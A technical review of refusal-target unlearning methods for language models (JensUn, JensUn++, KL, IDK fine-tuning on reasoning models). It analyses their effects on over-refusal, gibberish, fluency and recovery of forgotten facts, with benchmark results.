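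To test whether JensUn's gentler start means that it merely hides the facts, Singh and colleagues gave each unlearned model 600 further updates on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the five events. Forget accuracy rose to 40% for KL but only 3% for JensUn. Training on the LPF retain questions instead raised it to 51% for KL and 23% for JensUn, or 3% for a JensUn model that had unlearned for 400 steps. KL therefore removed less of the knowledge than JensUn, even though it damaged the model more.

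### Loops, or a stray "No"

Singh and colleagues attribute the KL model's low win rate largely to outputs that repeat a single token. Each repetition makes another more likely, and the response never gets back to the subject. They explain GradDiff's win rate of 0.22 the same way.

The repetitiveness scores support this for GradDiff, whose score fell to 442, but much less for KL, whose score fell only from 637 to 600. If a looping response scores about zero and all other responses stay the same, loops in 6% of responses would explain KL's score, but about 28% of its responses would have to lose outright to lower its win rate to 0.36. The true share of loops could be higher than 6%, since responses that start well and loop only at the end would lower the repetitiveness score less, but loops probably still aren't the main cause.

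The printed sample from the KL model suggests another kind of damage. When asked for the same one-sentence summary of *The Shining* as the DPO model, the KL model began "No, not that The Shining, the other one" and went on to describe the plot in a fluent and fairly funny way. The judge gave the response 7 points out of 10, compared with 9 for the original, because it used two sentences. The first word of the refusal had apparently become so probable that the model opened with it even here, and then had to continue from it. A single sample can't show how often this happened, but counting the responses that begin with "No" before and after unlearning would.

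### Refusals on neighbouring events

A model can avoid both problems and still refuse too much. The JensUn model responded to ten wordings of each of the 400 retain questions from training, and 4.2% of these 4,000 responses were refusals or fragments of refusals. For 88.2% of the questions, no wording produced a refusal.

The rate depended heavily on the topic. It was 0.5% for questions about space missions, 0.9% for other eruptions and earthquakes, 2.8% for questions related to Salem and 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars. These four rates average 3.3%, so the rate for the remaining questions, around the Battle of Talas, was probably well above the overall figure. If the five groups are the same size, it was about 8%.

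These rates are encouraging compared with TOFU, where plain IDK fine-tuning on 10 authors made the model refuse almost everything. But the model was trained to answer these questions during unlearning, so the rate could be higher on related questions outside the retain set. For example, the low rate for space missions may reflect the presence of Apollo 11 and Sputnik in the retain set. Peleg and colleagues' models had no such training on the shuttle's history, and all did badly on it. On the other hand, some of the 4.2% may be questions that the original model also declined to answer.

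The researchers also replaced "No idea" with "Don't know that". Forget accuracy was again 0%. The win rate was 0.44, lower than 0.48 but within the margin of error for a test of only 100 instructions. They conclude that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording, which seems fair for short, blunt refusals. But the test provides little evidence about a long, polite refusal, whose opening words, such as "I'm sorry", also begin many ordinary responses.

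### Does the damage come early?

If KL training does its harm in the first few updates, more training shouldn't make the model much worse. Doubling the number of steps from 200 to 400 barely changed the KL model's win rate, which went from 0.36 to 0.38. GradDiff's win rate fell from 0.22 to 0.15; its forget loss has no lower limit. Singh and colleagues also tracked the win rate during training and found that with KL it dropped early and never recovered.

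JensUn also damages the model early in training, but its advantage seems to be that the model recovers. Over the first 50 steps, retain loss rose and retain accuracy fell. By step 100 the model had forgotten every targeted fact, but retain accuracy only returned to its original level at around step 175. A developer who stopped as soon as forgetting was complete would therefore get a worse model.

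KL's learning rate was less than a third of JensUn's, so a high learning rate doesn't explain KL's poor result. When the researchers lowered KL's rate to a tenth of JensUn's, the model still revealed 66% of the facts, but its win rate had already fallen to 0.42. The win rate is based on only 100 instructions, so this is weak evidence that the damage came before the forgetting.

The balance between the two losses matters. When Singh and colleagues increased the weight on JensUn's retain loss from 0.5 to 3, forget accuracy rose from 0% to 38% and the win rate rose from 0.48 to 0.52. Their published results for different retain weights cover JensUn and several untargeted methods but not KL, so we don't know whether KL would do as well as JensUn with a heavier retain loss, or with a forget loss that starts weak and grows. The experiment also changed both losses at once, so it can't show which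 change helped.

The researchers compared KL and JensUn on only one model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters. JensUn also worked on two other models. On Phi-3 Mini, forget accuracy was 3% and the win rate was 0.51, although the repetitiveness score fell from 708 to 631. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, forget accuracy was 1% and the win rate was 0.52, but retain accuracy fell by 8 points, twice as much as on the smaller Llama. The researchers tested no larger models and used only single questions in English, without follow-ups.

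### The squeezing effect

Research on preference training offers a different explanation of how a loss can damage a model's output. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect" in DPO, in which training for too long makes even the preferred responses less likely. This happens because DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response. Probabilities must add up to 1, so most of the lost probability goes to the output that is already the most likely.

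Suppose a model is partway through unlearning the Salem question with DPO. It gives "Sarah" (a wrong name) a probability of 0.900 as the first word of its answer, "No" 0.099 and "Bridget" 0.001. One large gradient step that only pushes "Bridget" down lowers its logit by 0.999 and raises the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.953 for "Sarah", 0.047 for "No" and 0.0002 for "Bridget", so "No", the first word of the refusal, has lost about half its probability. DPO also raises the refusal directly, but this may not make up for the loss.

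*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends this work, adds that such downward pushes make models more likely to repeat themselves. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the basic effect in a simple classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. The paper also warns that the gap between preferred and rejected responses can grow while both become less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes a modified training step to limit them.

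The KL loss pushes down hardest on the most likely token and never pushes down one that is already improbable, so the squeezing effect can't explain the KL model's problems in the same way. At the start of unlearning, the three probabilities might be 0.900 for "Bridget", 0.099 for "Sarah" and 0.001 for "No". A KL step of the same size changes them to 0.798, 0.196 and 0.006. The refusal becomes six times as likely, but almost all the probability that the correct name loses goes to the wrong name. So KL training can also move probability to outputs that nobody chose, through a different mechanism. JensUn pushes in the same direction on a single token, so it doesn't prevent this by itself.

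When DPO uses a refusal as the preferred answer, the predicted effect depends on which output is most likely. Once the refusal is the most likely response, squeezing should make it even more likely, which would produce more refusals rather than more gibberish. The TOFU results fit this prediction, since the DPO models refused nearly everything in fluent sentences with almost no repetition. The results would also fit the simpler explanation that refusals spread between similar questions.

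Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, apply the idea to unlearning without a target. They used NPO to make a small Llama model forget 20 TOFU authors, then asked it which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Before unlearning, the model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterward, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The training had made the original sentence less likely, but the probability had moved to a paraphrase. To fix this, they also lower the probability of the model's own most likely outputs.

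With gradient ascent, the model answered a question about another author's parents by repeating the word "always". Li and colleagues attribute this repetition to the gradient of the log-probability rather than to squeezing. The gradient contains the factor $1/p$, so it grows as the old answer becomes less likely. The gradient of the KL refusal loss contains the same factor, but this loss increases the refusal's probability, so the factor shrinks during training. The lemma by Singh and colleagues also implies that the factor is largest at the start.

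### From one question to another

The lemma concerns the output for the question being trained on, while over-refusal concerns other questions. Ren and Sutherland's framework connects the two. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study over-refusal in safety training, where developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and it starts refusing harmless ones too. The framework takes the effect that a training step on question $x$ has on another question $x'$, which the TOFU case expressed as a product of two gradients, and splits it into three factors:

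$$\Delta\log p(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the quantity in the lemma. $K(x',x)$ measures how strongly a parameter change that affects one question's logits also affects the other's, and $A(x')$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The researchers apply the formula to the first token of the response because that token largely determines whether the model refuses or answers.

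Replacing KL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence changes $G$ directly, but $K$ depends on the model and the two questions. A better loss can therefore reduce the push toward refusal without making two similar questions easier to tell apart. This could explain why the same JensUn model refused 0.5% of the questions about space missions and 9.0% of those about the Cod Wars. Ren and Sutherland suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can also lead a model to reuse phrases from one question's answer in another's, or to keep repeating simple phrases. These behaviors resemble over-refusal and looping, but their hypothesis is about hallucination, not unlearning.

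### Equal losses, different outputs

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, question whether one can infer much about a model's output from its loss. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, made them forget one digit with several methods and compared the results with a network retrained without that digit. Four methods ended with nearly the same loss on the forgotten digit, between 4.37 and 4.40, and none of the four networks still recognised it. Yet the average distance between their logits and those of the retrained network ranged from 0.009 to 0.509.

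For linear regression they derive an exact formula for this distance. For GradDiff, the gap on the retain set is:

$$\text{gap}_R=\frac{\rho}{n}K_{rf}\Big(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\Big)^{-1}e_f$$

The vector $e_f$ holds the retrained model's errors on the forget set, $\rho$ is the weight on forgetting, $n$ is the number of training examples and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $K_{ff}$ describes how forget examples amplify one another's effect, and $K_{rf}$ describes how much of that effect reaches the retain examples. The damage therefore depends on both the loss and the relationship between the forget and retain sets. On TOFU, a rough version of these quantities predicted which retain examples unlearning would disturb most, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.49. Simpler predictors, such as each example's loss, did about as well.

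This agrees with LPF on one point: KL and JensUn reached almost the same forget accuracy, but the resulting models were very different to talk to. It gives little support to the explanation based on early gradients, because the formula describes only where training ends. Zhao and colleagues do report that training from the original model can end in a solution other than the one near the retrained model, and that their approximation fails there, so early updates could still have lasting effects. The retrained model is also a poor standard of comparison for refusal targets, since it mostly guesses instead of refusing.

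Nobody seems to have tested any of these accounts on unlearning with a refusal target, apart from Singh and colleagues' own experiments. A direct test would take fairly little compute, since one JensUn run on LPF takes about 15 minutes on two graphics processors. Researchers could keep the KL retain loss and multiply the gradient of the KL forget loss at each token by the weight $w(q_k)$, treating the weight as a constant. This would reproduce JensUn's forget gradient exactly. If the win rate rose from 0.36 to about 0.48, the forget gradient would be the cause. If it stayed low, the retain loss would be the more likely reason for JensUn's success.

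## Four sensitive topics: gibberish after the refusal

On LPF, JensUn removed every targeted fact and hardly changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Peleg and colleagues, three of whom also worked on JensUn, later used it to make a Llama model unlearn four topics in turn. A judge marked 77.2% of the model's responses to questions about those topics as gibberish. With the researchers' revised method, JensUn++, the rate was 0.0%. That model refuses in a complete sentence, but it still refuses some questions it should answer.

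### Four topics and their surroundings

The test set, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's 13-year conservatorship, a form of legal guardianship. The last two resemble real removal requests, because the model should refuse questions about a person's health but still answer those about Jobs's career or Spears's albums.

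Each topic has 25 facts. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the figure of 73 seconds and asks which shuttle broke apart. An indirect question asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. The researchers use indirect questions only for testing. Every question has 15 variants, and the forget scores are again worst-case.

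The retain questions are sorted into sixteen tiers, numbered 0 to 15, from subjects close to each topic to distant ones, except that Salem has no tier 0. For Challenger, tier 0 questions are about the shuttle apart from the disaster, such as what covered its nose cap. Tier 1 covers the Columbia disaster, and tier 15 covers the International Space Station. The model trains on half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10 and on none from tiers 11 to 15.

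Two other groups of retain questions resemble the forget questions only on the surface. Syntactic questions copy their form, as in "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" Lexical questions reuse a word, such as "Challenger" in a question about which company makes the car of that name (Dodge). A last group covers general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

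To test whether their fuller dataset was necessary, Peleg and colleagues also trained models on an LPF-style version of the Challenger data, with only direct forget questions and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. In the resulting JensUn model, the capitalised name alone could trigger part of the refusal. The model inserted "No" into six of its answers to ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", but only two when the word was lowercase. When asked for the antonym of "Challenger" in the context of a title competition, it repeated "No" over and over, though it correctly answered "Defender" when the word was lowercase.

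Even with the LPF-style data, JensUn++ matched the original model on syntactic and lexical questions, scoring 36% and 70%. On tier 0, however, its score fell from 44% to zero, and it refused to say when the shuttle first flew. After training on SUITE, it scored 36% on tier 0. A better loss can keep the model from refusing questions that merely share a word or sentence pattern with the forgotten topic, but the model apparently needs examples to learn to distinguish the disaster from the rest of the shuttle's history.

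### "No idea No idea No"

JensUn's target is less simple than the phrase "No idea" suggests. Singh and colleagues repeat the phrase and cut it to the length of the original answer. If the refusal has $m$ tokens $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and the old answer $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, the target at position $t$ is:

$$y^{\text{target}}_t=r_{((t-1)\bmod m)+1},\qquad t=1,\dots,|y|$$

If each word is one token, a one-token answer gives the target "No", and a two-token answer gives "No idea". A five-token answer gives "No idea No idea No".

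A chat model normally ends a response with an end-of-text token, which makes the software stop generating. The formula doesn't include this token, since every position holds a piece of the refusal. If the old answer's length includes its own end-of-text token, the target puts "No" or "idea" where the model used to stop. The formula doesn't specify whether the training code adds a stop token afterwards.

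The outputs suggest that the model learned to start the refusal but not to finish it. When Peleg and colleagues asked which doctor blamed the "Evil Hand" for the behaviour of girls in Salem, the JensUn model repeated "no" until the text ended. When asked which Apple board member advised Jobs on his cancer treatment, it repeatedly output "Novalis", a German Romantic poet. The response about Britney Spears that turned "No idea" into the band No Doubt came from the same experiment.

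The researchers describe this pattern and measure how common it is, but they don't test what causes it. The target suggests two possible routes.

One possible explanation is that the model was doing what it was trained to do. The judge's instructions list a run of "nonononono" as an example of gibberish, so a model that copied a long target perfectly could fail the test. Some of the 77.2% may therefore be responses that the loss rewarded. This would be easy to check by counting the responses that contain only pieces of "No idea".

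The other route would explain Novalis and No Doubt. A one-token answer trains the model to output "No" but not what to output next. Even with longer answers, training always supplies the correct earlier tokens of the target, so the model learns what follows "No idea" but not how to get back to the refusal after "No doubt". If it gets the second word wrong, it continues as it would continue any text with that opening.

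Gibberish would be less likely to arise in either way if the target contained the refusal phrase once, followed by an end-of-text token. Running JensUn with that target and changing nothing else would show how much of the gibberish comes from repeating and cutting the phrase.

### Why the earlier scores looked good

Singh and colleagues tested JensUn's fluency on AlpacaEval instructions and its over-refusal on retain questions, so neither test covered the forgotten topics. Their forget accuracy measures only whether the correct answer appears, so output that repeats "no" endlessly passes.

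On SUITE, the same contrast appears within a single model. After the Llama model unlearned all four topics at once with JensUn, 82.5% of its forget-set responses were gibberish, but its MMLU accuracy was 58.3%, slightly above the original's 58.0%. Its relative generation quality, a percentage version of win rate where 50 means no loss, was 45.9. The retain loss explains the contrast because it keeps the model close to its old output on the retain questions, and this protection seems to extend to ordinary instructions. On forget questions, only the target determines what the model should write.

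The gibberish rate looks reliable. Fourteen people classified responses from these experiments, and the judge disagreed with them on only 4 of 278. The original models produced gibberish less than 1% of the time, so the questions themselves don't cause it.

JensUn had a higher gibberish rate than NPO, which doesn't specify an output. NPO's rate was 25.3% on the same four topics with the same Llama model. Whether a refusal target makes the output coherent evidently depends on how developers write it.

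### Readable refusals on TOFU

Training a model on fixed refusals doesn't always make it produce gibberish. Yuan and colleagues' IDK-tuned TOFU models refused far too often, but in readable sentences. Each of their training targets was a single complete sentence, and ordinary fine-tuning also usually puts an end-of-text token after each answer.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, show how an untargeted loss can favour gibberish. Their example is a TOFU question asking which book by an invented author, Edward Patrick Sullivan, was most influenced by his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gives its own correct answer a log-likelihood of -0.007. A model retrained without the author's data answers with a made-up title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and that response scores -0.998. The word "keen" repeated many times scores -1.501. An objective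 that favours unlikely text therefore rewards "keen keen keen" more than a fluent wrong answer.

Lu and colleagues' own method, DareU, trains a classifier to estimate whose data a response came from, then uses reinforcement learning to lower the classifier's score for the people who asked for removal. In this example, the classifier gives the invented title 0.006 and the repeated word 0.282, so the training would favour the coherent response. They also argue that refusals harm privacy by making it obvious whose data the developer has removed. DareU would avoid this here by favouring an invented book title, which is the kind of output that a refusal target is supposed to prevent.

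Their explanation fits gradient ascent but not JensUn, whose loss rewards one particular string rather than unlikely text in general. IDK fine-tuning also rewards particular strings. This makes the repeated and truncated target the most likely source of JensUn's gibberish, although the comparison is indirect because the TOFU experiments used other models, data and losses, and Peleg and colleagues did not run IDK fine-tuning on SUITE.

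### The repair, step by step

JensUn++ keeps the Jensen-Shannon divergence for both the forget and the retain loss. It changes the target, the weight of each token, the balance between the two losses and the order of the training data.

The researchers based each model's refusal target on its own words. They asked the original model about things nobody could know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on 12 May 1863, or the currency of "Thalvoria", which doesn't exist. They then took a typical reply and put "Unfortunately," in front of it. The target was "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." for Llama and "Unfortunately, I cannot answer this question." for Qwen. Ministral's was "Unfortunately, I can't assist with that", which sounds more like a policy refusal than a lack of knowledge.

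The target contains this sentence once and in full, regardless of the old answer's length. The published description doesn't mention an end-of-text token here either. But the sentence resembles one the model can already complete, so after "I am unable to", its earlier training should lead it to finish the sentence and end the response, whereas "No" can begin almost any response.

**More weight on the first token.** JensUn counts every position equally. JensUn++ gives half the total weight to the first token and divides the rest evenly:

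$$w_1=\frac12,\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{2(|y|-1)}\quad(t\geq 2)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the sequence. The weights emphasize the first token because a wrong one misdirects the whole response. The same weights apply to retain answers, where they address a weakness of TOFU's retain loss. In the earlier example of a 20-token answer with an improbable first token, putting half the weight on that token would raise the ordinary retain loss from 0.08 to 0.61.

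**Refusing after part of the old answer.** To keep the model from completing an old answer that has already begun, JensUn++ puts the first $i$ tokens of that answer before the refusal in half of the training examples. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the probability of each length is:

$$\pi(0)=\frac12,\qquad \pi(i)=\frac12\cdot\frac{1/i}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}1/k}\quad(1\leq i\leq n)$$

When the answer has four tokens, the refusal starts immediately in 50% of cases, after one token in 24%, after two in 12%, after three in 8% and after all four in 6%. A training text for the question about Challenger's flight might be "73 Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

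The loss makes "Unfortunately" the target at every position up to the switch, so the example trains the model to refuse immediately, and to refuse if "73" is already there, without training it to produce the "73".

**Balancing the two gradients.** At each step, the researchers compute the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the logits, $g_f$ and $g_r$, and rescale the forget loss:

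$$\alpha=\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_F+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_R$$

The small constant $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ prevents division by zero, and the rescaling applies only when both losses are above that value. For Llama, $\lambda_f$ is 0.33 and $\lambda_r$ is 1. Suppose the forget gradient is 0.30 and the retain gradient is 0.06. Then $\alpha$ is about 0.2, and the forget gradient shrinks to 0.02. If the forget gradient later falls to 0.01 while the retain gradient stays the same, $\alpha$ is about 6 and the rescaled forget gradient is again 0.02. With rescaling, the forget gradient on the logits is therefore always about a third the size of the retain gradient.

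This step fits badly with the original explanation of JensUn's success, that the Jensen-Shannon divergence already keeps the forget and retain gradients close in size. Peleg and colleagues report that the forget gradient dominates early in training and the retain gradient later. The divergence may still balance them better than KL does, but evidently further control is still needed.

The researchers train the model on each retain question together with a forget question of the same format. They pair each syntactic question with the forget question it imitates, so the model has to refuse the question about Challenger's 73 seconds and answer the one about Usain Bolt. They also sometimes place a forget question and its refusal before a retain question. The model then has to answer normally after a refusal, which should discourage it from refusing everything that follows.

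### What each step contributes

The researchers removed the steps one at a time and retrained Llama on the Challenger topic to measure each step's effect. The table gives percentages, except for response quality, which is relative generation quality.

| Version | Facts still revealed | Retain accuracy | Tier 0 accuracy | Gibberish | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 51.1 | 44 | 0.6 | 50 |
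| Full JensUn++ | 0 | 50.5 | 36 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| No refusal after a partial answer | 48 | 50.6 | 36 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| No loss on the old answer's tokens | 0 | 48.8 | 32 | 0.0 | 45.4 |
| No gradient balancing | 0 | 49.8 | 40 | 0.1 | 48.0 |
| No pairing | 0 | 48.0 | 36 | 0.0 | 48.5 |
| No "Unfortunately," | 8 | 49.2 | 32 | 0.0 | 48.0 |

The gibberish column hardly changes, so none of these steps alone can explain the repair. Peleg and colleagues attribute it to the new loss configuration for the refusal string. Every version in the table uses both a full-sentence refusal and extra weight on the first token, so the experiments don't separate their effects. The full sentence seems the more likely cause because it corrects the obvious defect in JensUn's target.

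Training the model to refuse after a partial answer matters most for forgetting. Without this, the model still revealed 48% of the facts, even though its training loss had fallen below one millionth. It had learned to refuse almost only in the form used in training.

Balancing also affects forgetting more than fluency. The unbalanced version failed to forget at the usual learning rate, so the researchers had to raise the rate about thirteenfold to get the result in the table. On most other measures, that result looks as good as the full method's. When they retrained both models on retain questions, however, the unbalanced model revealed 44% of the facts and the balanced one 16%. Dropping "Unfortunately," had a similar effect, with 48% of the facts coming back.

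Pairing raised JensUn++'s retain accuracy from 48.0% to 50.5%, a gain of 16 questions out of about 650. For four other methods, including JensUn, pairing mainly improved forgetting. Without pairing, the share of facts that JensUn revealed rose from 0% to 12%.

The choice of retain questions had a modest effect in this experiment. Leaving out the syntactic questions lowered retain accuracy by 2 points, and leaving out the lexical or general ones lowered it by 1 point or less. The model did slightly better on lexical questions without training on them, perhaps because tier 0 already includes the word "Challenger" in harmless questions. One question in tier 0 is worth 4 points, so the differences in the tier 0 column are too small to rank the steps.

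### Results on three models

The full test used the 3-billion-parameter Llama, a Ministral model of similar size from Mistral, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen from Alibaba. Each model unlearned Challenger, Salem, Jobs and Spears, in that order. The table shows the results after the fourth topic.

| Model | Facts still revealed | Gibberish | Retain accuracy | Tier 0 accuracy | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Response quality |
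|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 752 | 50 |
| Llama, JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 689 | 38.1 |
| Llama, JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 38.7 | 57.8 | 728 | 48.5 |
| Ministral, original | 88 | 0.2 | 53.1 | 38.7 | 65.3 | 801 | 50 |
| Ministral, JensUn | 4 | 73.2 | 47.9 | 24.0 | 64.1 | 642 | 40.3 |
| Ministral, JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 50.1 | 29.3 | 64.5 | 707 | 45.9 |
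| Qwen, original | 89 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 79.8 | 808 | 50 |
| Qwen, JensUn | 2 | 91.9 | 52.5 | 38.7 | 79.7 | 650 | 27.3 |
| Qwen, JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 37.3 | 79.7 | 740 | 36.2 |

With JensUn++, the gibberish almost disappeared on all three models. Responses in this test stop after 50 tokens, which is long enough to show any gibberish that follows a refusal of about ten tokens. When the models unlearned all four topics at once, the gibberish rate was again at most 0.1% with JensUn++, compared with 82.5% to 90.3% with JensUn.

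Gibberish also does not seem to be a sign of more thorough forgetting. After the all-at-once runs, the researchers retrained the models on the retain questions. They then recovered between 18% and 45% of the facts from the JensUn models, and between 11% and 23% from the JensUn++ models.

### What JensUn++ still damages

Response quality remains a problem for Qwen. Its score of 36.2 means that the judge preferred the original model's responses more often than the JensUn++ model's, by about 28 comparisons in every 100. Qwen scored 44.4 when it unlearned all four topics at once, so much of the loss may come from training in four separate rounds.

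These scores are less certain than the gibberish rates. The judge often changed its verdict when the researchers reversed the order of the two responses, and they counted a win only if both orders gave the same winner. Human raters agreed much less about quality than about gibberish. The raters also found the judge too harsh on the Llama model trained with JensUn++. That might explain a small gap, but is unlikely to explain one as large as Qwen's.

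Repetitiveness scores fell by 3% on Llama, 8% on Qwen and 12% on Ministral, though shorter answers may account for some of this.

The loss of knowledge is clearest on the closest retain questions, tier 0, which has 75 test questions across three topics. JensUn++ reduced correct answers from 33 to 29 on Llama, from 29 to 22 on Ministral and from 30 to 28 on Qwen. When Ministral unlearned everything at once, it answered only 17 correctly, two fewer than with JensUn, although it also revealed none of the forgotten facts. Overall retain accuracy in that run fell only from the original model's 53.1% to 51.3%, which understates the loss because tier 0 is such a small part of the test.

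At least some of these errors are refusals. The original Llama correctly stated that Daniel Kottke went to India with Steve Jobs in 1974. The JensUn++ model replied that it could not verify this, and it gave the same reply about the material on the shuttle's nose cap. Peleg and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers in tier 0 are refusals.

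## Reasoning models: refusing in the answer or in the reasoning

The models in the earlier cases normally answer at once, so the first few words largely decide whether they refuse. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 first writes out its reasoning, often at length, and only then gives an answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) calls the first part the reasoning trace. For a question $x$, the probability of a trace $c$ followed by an answer $a$ is:

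$$p(c,a \mid x;\theta)=p(c \mid x;\theta)\;p(a \mid x,c;\theta)$$

Developers who replace only the answer with a refusal train how the model answers after a given reasoning trace, and the trace may still state the forgotten fact. If they replace the trace as well, they train the model to reason differently, and the change could spread to questions it should think through.

### One question, three refusal targets

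Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added reasoning traces to TOFU's 4,000 questions about invented authors. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question to fit a real author and collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the rewritten question. GPT-4o then wrote a trace for the original question in the style of that reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 on these traces and answers, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors.

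One question asks which award Xin Lee Williams received for the book "The City That Crumbled". The original trace recalls the Northern Star Award, checks it and settles on it. The researchers compared three refusal targets:

- **Answer IDK** replaces only the answer. The original trace stays in the training text, but the loss skips it, so the model learns to refuse right after a trace that names the award.
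- **Direct IDK** also replaces the trace, with a flat statement of ignorance. The example reads "I apologize, but I don't know that", followed by the answer "That hasn't been included in my training data."
- **Reasoned IDK** ends in the same answer but has a trace of more than 300 words. It opens with "Hmm, let's see", restates the question, fails to place the author or the book, considers inventing an award and ends unsure how to proceed. GPT-4o wrote these traces under instructions to show confusion without guessing.

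The training loss is the same as in IDK fine-tuning, with an ordinary retain loss. In the Reasoned IDK example, the refusal is 8 of about 326 words, so if the loss averages over tokens, as in TOFU, the refusal contributes roughly 2% of the terms in that average.

### Scores for the answer and the reasoning

Utility is the harmonic mean that Yuan and colleagues used on TOFU, but without probability and the truth ratio. Answer forgetting combines the same measures on the forget set, except token entropy, and inverts them so that a higher score means more forgetting.

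Traces need a different comparison, because a model can give the same reasoning steps in another order. Yoon and colleagues match each sentence $s^*_j$ of the original trace with the most similar sentence $s_i$ of the new one and average the results:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s^*_j)$$

They calculate this with ROUGE and embedding similarity, add a GPT-4o rating of how much of the fact the trace retains, and combine the inverted scores into a measure of reasoning forgetting.

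| Target | Authors to forget | Passes over the data | Utility | Answer forgetting | Reasoning forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer IDK | 2 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Answer IDK | 10 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Answer IDK | 20 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Direct IDK | 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Direct IDK | 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Direct IDK | 20 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
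| Reasoned IDK | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Reasoned IDK | 10 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Reasoned IDK | 20 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Answer IDK puts the refusal only in the answer, so the reasoning can still reveal what the model was meant to forget. With 2 authors to forget, the old facts almost vanished from the answers but remained in the reasoning traces.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that Reasoned IDK gives the best balance, because its average across the three scores is the highest. Its lead over Answer IDK is clear with 2 authors (0.60 against 0.56) but nearly disappears with 10 (0.476 against 0.474). Reasoned IDK also has the lowest utility on every task.

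The utility column understates that difference because the researchers trained for up to five passes and reported the last one at which utility was at least 0.6. Reasoned IDK fell below that limit by the third pass with 2 or 10 authors to forget and by the second with 20, so it lost utility sooner than the other targets. One possible but untested reason is that its traces begin much like ordinary ones, and the model learns to continue such openings with doubt.

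The stopping rule also helps explain why forgetting got weaker with more authors. The learning rate for 10 and 20 authors was a fifth of the rate for 2. With 20 authors, Reasoned IDK trained for only one pass, which was the warm-up, when the learning rate climbs from zero.

The Direct IDK result is hard to interpret. Yoon and colleagues write that forgetting appeared complete by the fourth pass with 2 authors, but the table gives an answer-forgetting score of 0.34 at that point, and a model that refused every question should score close to 1. They also found that forcing the model to skip its reasoning, or to replace it with one short phrase, brought back much of the old answers' wording, so the refusal may depend on a particular reasoning trace.

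### Refusals, false answers and broken text

Neither forgetting score checks whether the output makes sense. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, point out that an unrelated stream of tokens scores well on reasoning forgetting, because it resembles nothing in the original trace. They trained Reasoned IDK models again with the same stopping rule and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the answers to the forget-set questions. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

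| Authors to forget | Questions | Old fact revealed | Refusal | False answer | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 13 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 200 | 136 | 8 | 25 | 31 |
| 20 | 400 | 334 | 28 | 26 | 12 |

With 10 authors, incoherent answers were almost four times as common as refusals. There may have been more incoherent answers than that, since the judge counted answers that revealed the fact and then looped as revealed facts. The model still gave the old fact for most questions, so the stopping rule had ended training long before the model learned to refuse reliably.

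Reasoned IDK lowered utility from 0.79 to between 0.63 and 0.66. With 20 authors, gradient ascent on the traces left utility at 0.77 and removed slightly more of the old facts than Reasoned IDK did.

*GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also retested refusal training on R-TOFU. It scores a forget-set response 0 if the reasoning never closes or the text loops or turns to gibberish. Otherwise, a language model rates how natural the reasoning is and whether the response invents facts. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.98, and its refusal-trained versions scored between 0.26 and 0.33. Refusal-trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored between 0.46 and 0.50.

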